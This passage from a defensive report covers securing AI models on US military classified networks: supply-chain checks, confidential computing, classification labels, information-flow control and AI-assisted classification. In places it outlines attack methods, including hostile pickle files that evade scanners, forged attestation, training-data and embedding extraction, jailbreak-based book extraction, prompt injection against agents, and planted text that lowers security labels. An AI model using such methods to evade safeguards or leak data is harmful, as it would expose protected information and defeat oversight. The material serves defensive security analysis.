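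*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. None included enough information to rebuild a file exactly. But the problem looks fixable. In a trial on four collections, adding two missing settings let the researchers reproduce seven of eight files bit for bit on x86 processors, the usual kind in servers. One compiler setting gave identical output on every platform they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

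Without an exact match, a defender has to judge which differences are harmless, and Liu and Tsai found that a targeted edit could evade their statistical test. DoD can avoid most of this problem by importing the signed original, compressing it on the high side and signing the result. It should still test the compressed version, because an attacker can design weights that behave well until they are compressed, and an exact rebuild would reproduce that flaw.

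### Files that run code

Some model files can run code as soon as a server opens them. Python's pickle format, for example, stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call almost any function on the machine, including one that runs system commands. The newer safetensors format avoids this risk by storing only the weights and a description of their layout.

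Many public models still use pickle. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found it in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Because the first figure includes older repositories, the difference doesn't show how fast pickle use is declining.

Scanners check model files for dangerous instructions before anyone opens them, but the common scanners are unreliable. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. ModelScan missed every example of a new attack in which the file alters a lookup table and then calls a forbidden function by its number instead of its name. The team's own scanner, DITTO, traces the instructions without executing them. It caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly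 flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones.

Another defence is a loader that blocks any function not on an approved list. The one built into PyTorch, a popular AI library, failed to load at least one model in 15.4% of the pickle repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled, and some other libraries switch it off for this reason. The researchers' replacement, PickleBall, builds a separate list for each library from its source code. It blocked every malicious model in their test and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones.

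Operators of a classified network can avoid choosing between these tools by accepting only formats that hold no code. If DoD needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, a team can convert it on an isolated low-side machine, then test and sign the result. Conversion removes hostile code from the file but does not remove a backdoor in the weights.

### Bills of materials and the guidance of March 2026

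A software bill of materials is most useful when somebody discovers a flaw in a common library. An administrator can search these lists to find every affected server instead of inspecting each one. A bill of materials for AI also includes details such as the model it was built from, the sources of its training data and its known limitations.

Buyers can check the software list far more easily than the model's origins. A tool can compare the libraries on a server with the list by hash, but nobody can reconstruct a full list of training documents from the weights. In *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility*, a paper from a company that sells AI for field devices, Tzoumas (2026) calls part of this gap permanent.

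The main official advice on the AI supply chain is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*, first published in October 2025 by the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. NSA and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the UK put their names to the version of 5 March 2026. They also helped to revise and expand it, according to a summary of changes from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). The advice is often called NSA's guidance of March 2026, and NSA lists it among its own publications.

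The agencies recommend hashes, signatures, file formats that cannot run code, and bills of materials for both software and AI. Each organisation should keep a registry of the exact model versions it has verified, tested and approved. External data should stay on isolated machines until it passes tests. For hardware, the agencies want signed drivers and firmware (the software built into a device) and a separate network for managing the machines.

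The agencies also suggest pruning or fine-tuning a downloaded model, because changing the weights can break up malware hidden in them. But the changed model no longer matches the supplier's signature, and tests of the original may not apply to it. The agencies don't discuss these drawbacks.

The guidance is voluntary and general. It leaves each organisation to set its own priorities, has no separate rules for classified networks and barely covers weight theft. A team importing a model to SIPRNet could use it as a checklist, but would still need DoD's own rules.

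### Crossing the gap

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills a terabyte. Moving it over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes more than two hours, and a cross domain solution that inspects everything may take much longer. Inspection also achieves less than it does for documents, because the weights are just a long series of numbers. The guard can still confirm that the file has a valid structure and signature.

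Couriers are therefore a reasonable way to move large models. The sender encrypts the disk and sends the key separately, so a thief who copies the disk cannot read it. A disk that has been connected to a secret machine should not go back to the low side, because it could carry secrets out.

On the high side, an administrator verifies the signature and adds the model to the registry. DoD likewise advises keeping models in a secure catalogue, from which other missions can reuse them. The remaining danger is that someone with administrator rights could replace the weights after the check. Repeating the check at every load helps, but that person might also be able to alter the checking program.

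### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing uses chip features to prevent administrators from accessing a running program's memory. It also provides remote attestation, in which the chips send a signed report of what software they started.

Language models run mostly on graphics processors. NVIDIA publishes few details of how confidential computing works on its processors, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the design from patents, open code and experiments on the H100 chip.

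1. The server's main processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer inside the computer, and encrypts its memory with a temporary key. The server's own operating system cannot read that memory.
2. The graphics processor starts up and checks the signature on each piece of its firmware before running it.
3. The virtual machine and the graphics processor agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for the different channels between them. They use these keys to encrypt or sign the data they exchange through unprotected memory.
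4. A firewall in the graphics processor shuts the server out of the protected memory, where the weights are unencrypted, and out of most control settings. Gu and colleagues probed these settings from outside and got zero from 99.78% of them. Another 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not explained what they all do.
5. The graphics processor signs a report with a key that traces back to a secret burned into the chip. The report has 64 records, with hashes of components such as firmware and settings. A checking program follows the certificates back to NVIDIA, asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values. The main processor supplies a similar report on the virtual machine.
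6. If both reports pass, a separate key server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

Step 5 relies on two online NVIDIA services, which an isolated network cannot reach. Administrators must copy the revocation lists and reference values onto the network, and a chip that NVIDIA recently revoked will pass until they do.

Attestation reports cover the firmware and startup software but not the model weights. The software in the virtual machine should therefore check the weights' signature before loading them, and the reports then show that this check took place. They don't show that the model is free of backdoors or can resist planted instructions.

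Gu and colleagues also found that commands to the graphics processor leaked information. Their contents were encrypted, but most of their metadata was not, so an intruder who controlled the server could follow the sequence of commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them.

Confidential computing slows a model only slightly when it answers questions. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of speed of about 1% to 3% on a well-configured server, 10% to 13% for training, and 30% to 40% with poor settings. They work for a confidential computing company, and they measured only the loss of speed, not whether the protection works.

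A customer who rents a model from a cloud provider cannot turn this protection on alone. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 defences for hosted models and found that all the hardware and cryptographic protections against the provider needed the provider's cooperation. DoD would have to require them in its contracts.

### Physical attacks on the chips

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of the main processors on which this scheme depends. Most of the attacks exploit a weakness in how these processors encrypt memory:

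encrypted data = E(key, memory address, data).

The memory encryption has no input that changes over time, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. An attacker who watches the memory can gradually build a dictionary of encrypted values and what they stand for. An earlier design for personal computer processors avoided this, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, and server makers wanted up to a terabyte.

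The attacker watches the memory by fitting a small device called an interposer between a memory module and its socket. The interposers in two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to newer memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that needs no interposer.

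| Attack | Target | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access; a device that reads memory traffic | Breaks secrecy and attestation |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access; a device that makes two addresses point to one place | Extracts secrets |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Physical access; an altered operating system; a device costing under $1,000 | Extracts Intel attestation keys and other secrets |
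| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, 2026 | AMD's EPYC Milan processors | Software only | Extracts the root secret behind attestation |

Chuang and colleagues bypassed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking NVIDIA's chip. They used the stolen Intel key to forge reports about the virtual machine, then passed off a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own. Their machine passed attestation while running its work without protection. Intel told them that it could not change the memory encryption through an update, and Intel (2025) maintains that the technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind.

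Servers in guarded buildings are harder to attack this way, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out, because someone has to install the device on the machine. But an enemy can buy the same type of processor, extract its key at home and use the key to forge reports. If the enemy can also get onto the network, its machine could pose as a protected server and request the weights. Chuang and colleagues propose accepting reports only from listed processors in places known to be secure. DoD could do this fairly easily because it knows which machines are on its secret networks, but the server in the truck would need other protection.

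The software attack on AMD's chips may be more worrying in a guarded building, because a rogue administrator might be able to carry it out without opening a server cabinet. It affects an older generation of processors, which DoD should not rely on to protect model weights.

### What an enemy gains from stolen weights

An enemy with the weights can look for attacks in private, with no logs, no limit on the number of tries and no analysts to notice strange answers. The enemy can also use the model's internals to calculate which changes to a text would bring the answer closest to the one it wants. The PISmith attacks on Meta-SecAlign show how well attacks prepared on a copy of the model can work. Stolen weights therefore make planted documents more dangerous, even if the thief never enters the network again.

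If DoD has fine-tuned a model on secret documents, someone who steals the weights may be able to make the model repeat parts of those documents. The weights should then carry the same classification as the documents.

Model weights are large files, so capping how much data a server can send out makes them slow to steal over a network. If 400 staff each receive 50 answers of 4 kilobytes a day, the server needs to send only 80 megabytes daily. At that limit, a terabyte of weights would take 34 years to leak. The cap does not stop a person who can plug in a storage device, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte.

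DoD also rarely holds the only copy of a model. If a company runs the same model for its commercial customers, a spy can try to steal it from the company's commercial systems instead of the classified network.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, introduced a scale for how well an organisation protects its weights. Each level describes the attackers the organisation can probably stop.

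| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND judged that AI companies could not reach level 5 without help from the national security community. Since 2025 the SL5 Task Force has been working out what the level would require in practice, and the US Congress has ordered the NSA to write its own guidance on theft by hostile states.

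A classified data centre already has much of what level 5 requires, including isolation from the internet, armed guards, cleared staff and strict control of storage devices. Few AI companies have all of these. Level 5 also requires protection against threats from insiders and suppliers, where classified facilities have a weaker record. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst with a clearance, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks. Classified data centres also get their graphics processors, the processors' closed firmware and most of their software from the same companies that supply everyone else.

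RAND also recommended confidential computing to protect weights in use, but the attacks since 2025 have shown that this protection is weaker than it seemed. A locked room inside a classified data centre, with a few administrators who must work in pairs, probably comes close to level 5 for the building and the network. The same is hard to argue for the hardware, and no public test has measured a classified facility against the scale. An ordinary server room on SIPRNet, with many administrators and disk ports, may fall well short of level 5.

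### DeepSeek and open weights

The defence act for fiscal 2026 bars DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from the systems of the US intelligence agencies. When a downloaded model runs on an isolated network, the main concern is a backdoor or a hidden slant in the weights, rather than the usual objection to DeepSeek's app, that users' data goes to China. Nobody can reliably find either in a large model, so it is reasonable to exclude a supplier that answers to a rival state.

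A ban by name is hard to apply to models derived from the banned one. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and other developers have fine-tuned them or trained their own models on DeepSeek's output. The resulting models may carry an American company's name. An accurate bill of materials would reveal such a model's origin, but tests of the model might not.

Whether to use open-weight models from trusted suppliers is a harder decision. DoD can examine their internals with probes, train them to resist planted instructions and keep an approved version for as long as it likes. The supplier cannot withdraw the model, which is an advantage after the dispute with Anthropic.

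The main argument against open weights is that the enemy can get them without stealing them. DoD can fine-tune its copy to make it differ from the public version, but attacks developed on the public version may still work. The best open models are also some months behind the best proprietary ones.

For a system that reads only documents from US and allied forces, being able to inspect and keep the model is probably worth more than having secret weights, because the enemy has few ways to deliver an attack. Secret weights are a more valuable defence for a system that reads captured files, but an office should still not assume that the weights will stay secret.

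### Destroying weights and keys

DoD requires the owner of a retired system to dispose of the model's data, weights and test results, and the containers (packaged copies of the software) and web applications that served the model. The owner must follow NSA's manual on wiping and destroying storage devices. In a cloud, where DoD cannot shred the provider's disks, the owner destroys the encryption keys instead.

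Destroying the encryption key is a quick way to make even a terabyte of weights unusable, but it works only if every copy was encrypted and nobody has kept the key. After two years in service, a model may also have copies in backups, on a courier's disk and on servers in the field, as well as a compressed version. Recording each copy in a registry when it is made is the best protection against forgetting one.

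An office could keep one encrypted copy of a model's weights offline instead of destroying every copy at once. It would hold the key elsewhere and keep the copy until the reports that relied on the model no longer matter. If someone later discovers a backdoor, investigators will want the exact weights to work out which answers it affected.

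## Access control and need to know

An intact model on a well-guarded server can still reveal information to a cleared user who has no need to know it. Military lawyers face this problem even with unclassified material. DeLaCerda, in *Large Language Models*, an article for Air Force lawyers, notes that each service's legal corps includes both prosecutors and defence counsel for the same cases. If both use the same chatbot, and DoD has approved it for controlled unclassified information, both may type their case files into it. If the chatbot also learns from what people type, part of the defence's plan could appear in an answer to the prosecutor. Oliverio (2026) reports in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that on 31 August 2026 DoD opened another shared chatbot, ChatGPT Mil, for work with such information.

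The need-to-know rule is meant to prevent such leaks. A person may see a document only if they have the clearance for it and need it for their duties. In the 1970s, computer scientists worked out how a machine could enforce much of this.

### Labels and the rules for reading and writing

The standard model comes from two researchers at MITRE, Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*. Every document has a label with two parts. One is a level, from Unclassified up to Top Secret. The other is a set of compartments, each of which stands for a project or a type of source that needs separate approval. A person's clearance is a label of the same form. One label dominates another if it is at least as high in level and includes all the other's compartments:

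(level₁, set₁) dominates (level₂, set₂) if level₁ ≥ level₂ and set₁ ⊇ set₂.

Sometimes neither of two labels dominates the other. In Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, for example, Top Secret with compartment A dominates Secret with compartment A but cannot be compared with Secret with compartment B.

Bell and LaPadula's model has two main rules:

1. A session may read a document only if the session's label dominates the document's.
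2. A session may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the session's.

The second rule applies to the session rather than the person. Otherwise, a general with a Top Secret clearance could not write a Secret memo. As Sandhu explains, someone cleared for Top Secret can log in at Secret, and that session can write Secret memos because it cannot read anything higher.

The rule exists because people run programs they have not checked. Without it, a hostile program in a top secret session could copy a file to a place where a spy with a lower clearance can read it. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) shows why the two rules together prevent this. Information can get from document a to file b only through some process p, and the rules require b's label to dominate p's and p's to dominate a's. So b's label always dominates a's, whatever the program does. This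 guarantee is useful for a language model because nobody can predict what it will do with a text.

A report drawn from several sources needs a label too. It gets the lowest label that dominates all of them, which mathematicians call the least upper bound:

(level₁, set₁) + (level₂, set₂) = (the higher level, set₁ ∪ set₂).

A higher label would also be safe. But *Examples of Lattices in Computer Security Models*, a note the NSA released in 2011, explains that the lowest safe label avoids overclassification, which would hide the report from people entitled to read it.

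Compartments cover only part of need to know, so the model adds a table of who may open which file. The table must allow a request, and the request must also pass the label check.

The two rules protect only secrecy. Every session may read the local newspaper because it is unclassified, so a false load limit or a planted instruction in it can flow up to higher classification levels.

### Two analysts and three documents

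Suppose Avery and Blake both have top secret clearances and work on the same top secret network, but they are approved for different fictional compartments. Avery is approved for HERON, which covers intercepted messages, and Blake for MAPLE, which covers spies.

| Document | Label | Avery: Top Secret {HERON} | Blake: Top Secret {MAPLE} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' survey of the north bridge | Secret { } | May read | May read |
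| Intercepted enemy order | Top Secret {HERON} | May read | May not read |
| Report from a spy in the enemy's supply service | Secret {MAPLE} | May not read | May read |

Avery may not read the spy's report, although its level is below Avery's clearance, because {HERON} does not include MAPLE.

Both now ask the model whether the enemy can move tanks over the north bridge this week. The application may fetch the survey and the intercept for Avery, and the survey and the spy's report for Blake. It has to mark the answers as follows:

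- Avery's answer: Secret { } + Top Secret {HERON} = Top Secret {HERON}
- Blake's answer: Secret { } + Secret {MAPLE} = Secret {MAPLE}
- An answer from all three documents: Top Secret {HERON, MAPLE}

The best answer draws on all three documents, so neither analyst may read it. They need a supervisor with both approvals to read it. They can't swap answers either, because neither analyst's clearance dominates the label on the other's answer.

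If Avery wants only the load limit, the survey is enough. But if the search also fetches the intercept, the application should mark the answer Top Secret {HERON}, even if the model only repeats a number from the survey. Avery can avoid the higher marking by asking again in a Secret session with no compartments. The search then finds only the survey, and Avery can send the answer to Blake.

### How a language model strains the rules

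A language model rewrites what it reads into new sentences and keeps no record of which passage affected which word, so it can't carry markings over as a clerk can when copying a paragraph into a report. Sandhu's general principle is that unless we know what a program does, we have to assume that everything it reads flows into everything it writes. The safe label for an answer therefore combines the labels on all the text in the model's context, including earlier turns of the conversation. Once Avery has asked about the intercept, the model's later answers about road surfaces in the same conversation must also be labeled Top Secret {HERON}.

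The same logic applies to the weights, because training a model on a document counts as reading it. If DoD fine-tuned a model on all three documents, the weights would be Top Secret {HERON, MAPLE}, and strictly so would every answer, even a greeting. This strict labelling has some justification, because models store passages of their training text and can reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation.

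In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began producing other text. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data verbatim for about $200 in fees.

*Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, meaning that it would continue a passage with the exact next 50 tokens at least half the time. It had memorised little of most other books. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed et al., 2026) reported extracting 95.8% of the same novel almost word for word from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue.

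*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of copies of a text in the training data and the length of the extract the attacker types in. A spy's report that occurs once in a fine-tuning set should therefore be much harder to extract than Harry Potter, which appears on the web in many copies. But developers often run through a fine-tuning set several times, military documents quote each other heavily, and an insider may well know how a report begins. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of memorisation in a model trained on classified documents, so the weights should keep the full classification label.

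### Harmless facts that are secret together

Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items, even though combining the items' labels always yields Unclassified. No filter that checks documents one at a time can detect this.

Suppose one notice cancels leave for a bridging unit, another closes a road for three nights, and a fuel contract doubles deliveries to a northern town. Each is unclassified, but someone who reads all three can guess where an offensive will start and roughly when. Intelligence services have always pieced secrets together this way. The labour of finding such facts among thousands of others partly protected them, but a language model with a retrieval store removes most of that labour. A clerk who asks an innocent question about road closures might receive an answer that reveals the offensive.

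An office can write rules for the combinations of facts it foresees. For example, the application could raise an answer to Secret if it contains a unit's name, a place and a future date. The answer then takes the sources' combined label or the rule's label, whichever is higher. Such rules miss other combinations, and a user can evade them by asking for each fact in a separate conversation. Checking each user's questions over a week would catch more of this, but it requires storing and guarding everyone's questions for that long. For the most sensitive plans, it is probably safer to keep some of the individually harmless facts out of the store.

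### Four ways to build the system

| Design | What still leaks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model for each level | Information between compartments at the same level | A full set of hardware for each level |
| One shared model, with retrieval filtered by the user's permissions | Anything with a wrong label; shared caches and logs; anything in the weights | Accurate labels on every passage |
| A separately trained add-on for each compartment | Everything in an add-on, to everyone who may load it | Training and retraining; lost sources |
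| Tracking labels through every step | What an observer can infer from the agent's actions or timing | Tasks that the agent can no longer finish |

Running a separate model at each classification level follows from DoD's separate networks and is the easiest design to trust. The model on the secret network never receives a top secret document, so no attack can make it repeat one. Secret documents may still move up to the top secret network through a cross domain solution, because the rules allow information to flow upwards.

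The design does not protect Avery and Blake from each other, because they are on the same network. A separate model for every label in use would, but it would soon become expensive. Sandhu describes a scheme, based on military practice, with four levels and eight compartments. It allows 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, of which 21 were in use. Twenty-one copies of a one-terabyte model would fill 21 terabytes of chip memory, and many would sit idle most of the day.

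The alternative is multilevel security, in which a single system serves people with different clearances. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) says that such systems were costly to develop and rarely gave their most demanding military and intelligence customers the security they wanted. AI has renewed interest in the approach. Collins's *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (2026) reports that the Air Force's AI strategy prioritizes automating multilevel security.

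**Filtered retrieval.** Everyone shares one model, which the office has not trained on anything that any user is barred from seeing. When Blake asks a question, the application looks up Blake's label, removes every passage that the label does not dominate, searches the rest, and gives the best passages to the model. It should search with Blake's own permissions, not through an application account that can read everything. The model can't reveal the intercept to Blake because it never receives the intercept.

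If the application searched first and filtered afterwards, it might fetch five passages and discard four, and Blake would get a poor answer from the one left. Blake might also notice the gap and learn that the store holds four hidden passages about the north bridge. Filtering first avoids nearly all of this. A small leak can remain in keyword searches that weight a word by its rarity across the whole store, because hidden documents then affect the ranking of visible ones.

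Filtered retrieval is probably the best starting point for most offices, but it depends on the quality of the labels. An old report may have one marking on its cover and none on its paragraphs, so each passage has to take the label of the whole. Permissions also change, and the store's copy of them can be out of date. If Avery leaves the HERON project on Monday and the store copies its permissions from the personnel system on Fridays, Avery can read intercepts for four more days.

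The filter also enforces only the first of the two rules. It does not stop Avery from pasting the answer into a secret file, so the application has to compute a marking for the answer and other software has to enforce it. *enclawed* (2026), a design for a gateway between users and AI assistants, builds in both rules. It rejects permissions based on job roles as the main method, because a role lists which files a group may open, not how sensitive they are. Within compartments, it uses finer rules based on attributes. It leaves protection against tampered information for later, so planted text would still get through.

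**Add-ons for each compartment.** If an office wants a model to learn from compartmented documents, it can freeze the shared weights and train a small add-on for each compartment. The usual method replaces a block of weights W with

W + B × A,

where A and B are much smaller blocks. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With a common choice of size, A and B together contain about 262,000, or 0.4% of that. The server loads the HERON add-on for Avery and the MAPLE one for Blake. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman and colleagues, 2024) proposed this kind of scheme, with add-ons that the system combines according to what each user may access. If the office has to withdraw a document, it can discard one add-on and retrain it without touching the rest.

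An add-on can leak anything in its compartment to anyone who may load it, so it can't enforce a narrower need to know. If a supervisor loads both the HERON and MAPLE add-ons, every answer is labeled Top Secret {HERON, MAPLE}, whatever its subject. Like all fine-tuning, the add-ons also separate claims from their sources. They seem better suited to teaching a model a compartment's jargon than its facts.

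**Tracking labels.** The last design matters most when the model is an agent that can send messages or file requests. Information-flow control labels every piece of data, combines the labels when data is mixed, and checks them before each action. CaMeL does a version of this, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's version, FIDES.

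### How FIDES works

FIDES can use a list of permitted readers as its secrecy label. When two texts are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. If only Avery may read the intercept and only Blake may read the spy's report, nobody may read a mixture of the two. This matches the rule for combining compartments. A second label records whether the text is trusted, and a mixture of trusted and untrusted text is labeled untrusted.

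Suppose Avery tells an agent to summarise the new intercepts and message the summary to the convoy planners, who include Blake.

1. The agent fetches the intercepts. Their text is untrusted, because the enemy wrote it, and only people with HERON approval may read it.
2. As in Willison's two-model design, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks the second model to summarise the variable. The summary goes into another variable and inherits both labels.
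4. The planning model asks to send the second variable to the convoy planners. Ordinary software compares the recipients with the permitted readers, finds Blake outside the list and blocks the message.

Sometimes the planning model needs information from the hidden text before it can continue. FIDES can then restrict the second model to answering yes or no, or to choosing from a short list. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold a planted instruction. Officials could allow such an answer to pass in cases where they would not allow a sentence.

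The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last four columns of the table show the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Set-up | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
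| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every injection, whichever agent they protected. On a simple average of the four columns, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES with checks completed 50%. A secure agent ought to refuse some of the lost tasks, such as reading a file and obeying the instructions in it. Others failed because GPT-4o mixed up the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. Both models are old now, and newer ones would probably lose fewer tasks.

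The zeros provide little evidence about leaks between compartments. AgentDojo has no secrecy labels, so the researchers had to infer them from the tasks. In the tests, FIDES hid text in variables only when it was untrusted, regardless of whether it was secret. The researchers also treated answers to the user as harmless and checked labels only before tool calls. On a classified network, the answer is the most likely leak, so DoD would have to check answers too, which the design allows. As with CaMeL, planted text can still slant a summary.

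FIDES also lets through what Denning calls implicit flows. Suppose an agent reads the intercept and, if it mentions an attack, orders 40 trucks through an unclassified booking system. The order contains no secret words, but anyone who watches the bookings can guess what the intercept said. Bell and LaPadula's rules prevent this because a session that may read HERON material cannot write to an unclassified system. Costa and colleagues consider such a ban too restrictive for a useful agent, and they leave out leaks through timing. A business can reasonably accept these leaks, but for a headquarters it seems wiser to keep the strict rule between levels and use label tracking to separate compartments within a level.

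Labeling every answer with the combined classification of everything the model has read also overclassifies many answers. Costa and colleagues mention a partial remedy from other researchers, which identifies the passages that influenced an answer and regenerates it from those alone. If the new answer is as good, it can have the lower label. This automates what Avery did by logging in at Secret.

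### Text recovered from vectors

Copying the vectors in a retrieval store to a less protected machine can expose sensitive text, even though these lists of numbers look like noise. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes the extraction of sensitive text from vectors among the risks that retrieval creates.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known measurement of how much text can be recovered from stolen embeddings. The attacker guesses a text, runs it through the same encoder, compares the result with the stolen vector, corrects the guess and repeats. This method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. A passage of that length is about two sentences, enough to name a bridge, a date and a unit. Longer passages are harder to recover in full.

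Keeping the encoder secret does not fully protect the text behind its vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues translated vectors from an unknown encoder into those of a known one, without any examples of the same text encoded by both, and could then infer some of what the original passages said. A vector should therefore have the same label as its passage, and the store should filter, encrypt and delete the two together.

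### Shared caches and chat logs

Many servers cache the results of processing the start of a prompt, so that the next prompt with the same start runs faster. If all users share one cache, one user could guess the opening of another's prompt, send it and time the response. A fast response would suggest that somebody had recently sent the same words. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), a Stanford study, found that seven commercial providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between users.

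Guessing a whole prompt is hard, but prompts on a military network often begin with standard forms, which an attacker can guess one field at a time. A cache of finished answers is worse, because it can return one user's answer to another who asks a similar question. The fix is to reuse a cache entry only between sessions with the same label and the same documents. The model then repeats some work, so the service gets slower or needs more chips.

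A chat log must carry the combined labels of everything in it. If the application puts all its logs in one file, that file must carry the highest level and every compartment on the system. Sandhu notes that on some systems nobody has that clearance, so strictly speaking nobody could read the log, including the people looking for intruders. It is better to keep a separate log for each label and let security staff see who asked, when, and how many passages the application fetched. They can then ask someone with the right approval to open a suspicious entry.

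Questions can be secret even when the answers are not. If Blake asks about one bridge five times in a day, someone reading the log could guess where a spy is working. An office that trains its next model on old logs moves the information in them into the model's weights. DeLaCerda finds two problems with removing sensitive details before typing a question. The line between protected and unprotected information is often unclear, and a model that gets only vague facts gives vague help.

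### AI that decides classifications

All four designs depend on correct labels. On 5 October 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a trial in which AI will help set those labels. Lawrence reports that DoD is to begin a small deployment within six months, using an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the trial succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of DoD's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. By 24 November DoD was rolling out the system, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

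A program that applies one classification guide the same way every time could well make fewer mistakes than hundreds of hurried people. An Air Force notice in August said that hundreds of officials make classification decisions with outdated programs, and listed high error rates and frequent overclassification among the results. DoD also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Overclassification does military harm when it keeps an ally from seeing a warning in time. IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* reports that the Air Force wants ACME partly to share data faster between the services in combat. Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, has called for language models to transform the guides that tell staff how to classify, according to AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*.

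Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could help reduce both overclassification and underclassification, and that most of the information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He also warned that AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that allies with weaker security might then receive it. An enemy, he added, could piece together a secret from many separately declassified facts.

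If a program set the label too low on one page in a thousand, it would mislabel 140,000 of 140 million pages. People may do worse, and DoD has published no error rate for either. But a program that misreads one kind of document will misread every document of that kind, whereas different people make different mistakes. Mistakes also spread, because anyone who summarises a document copies its marking. An enemy or an insider might cause them deliberately by planting a sentence in a document's text that argues for a lower marking.

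Bell and LaPadula's rules give no protection against this. McLean (1987) showed why with an imaginary computer called System Z. When anyone asks for a file, System Z lowers every label to the bottom level and then opens the file. It satisfies the read and write rules at every moment but protects nothing. Some defenders of the model replied that it implicitly forbids changing labels. McLean answered that the published version includes a rule for changing them, and that a system with permanently fixed labels would be too rigid to use.

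DoD can correct a label that is too high when somebody complains, but it can't take back a document that an enemy has read because its label was too low. A sensible arrangement would let ACME raise a label by itself but only propose lowering one, leaving that decision to a named official. The official would need time to read the page, which would limit how fast the backlog could shrink. DoD should also measure how often labels are too high and how often they are too low separately, using documents whose correct labels experts have agreed on in advance, because a single accuracy figure could hide a dangerous number of labels that are too low.

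Software may soon write the access rules as well as the labels. FedTech (2025) reports that Voelker, a Navy speaker, would like an AI agent to draft rules on who may open a file, based on the classification in its tags. Only cafeteria staff could then update the lunch menu, and only the right people could see aircraft designs. This would save a lot of work, but if one program wrote the tag and another built the rule from it, a wrong tag would produce a wrong rule without a person there to catch the error. DoD did not immediately answer when Lawrence asked which AI models the trial would use.

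## Limiting what AI agents can do if hijacked

Labels and access rules control what a model can reveal, but a model with tools can also act. Suppose the authorising official lets the logistics headquarters turn its document assistant into a convoy agent. The agent reads reports, chooses routes, files requests with the transport unit and saves notes for later sessions. It needs an account to do this, and anyone who can steer the agent can use that account.

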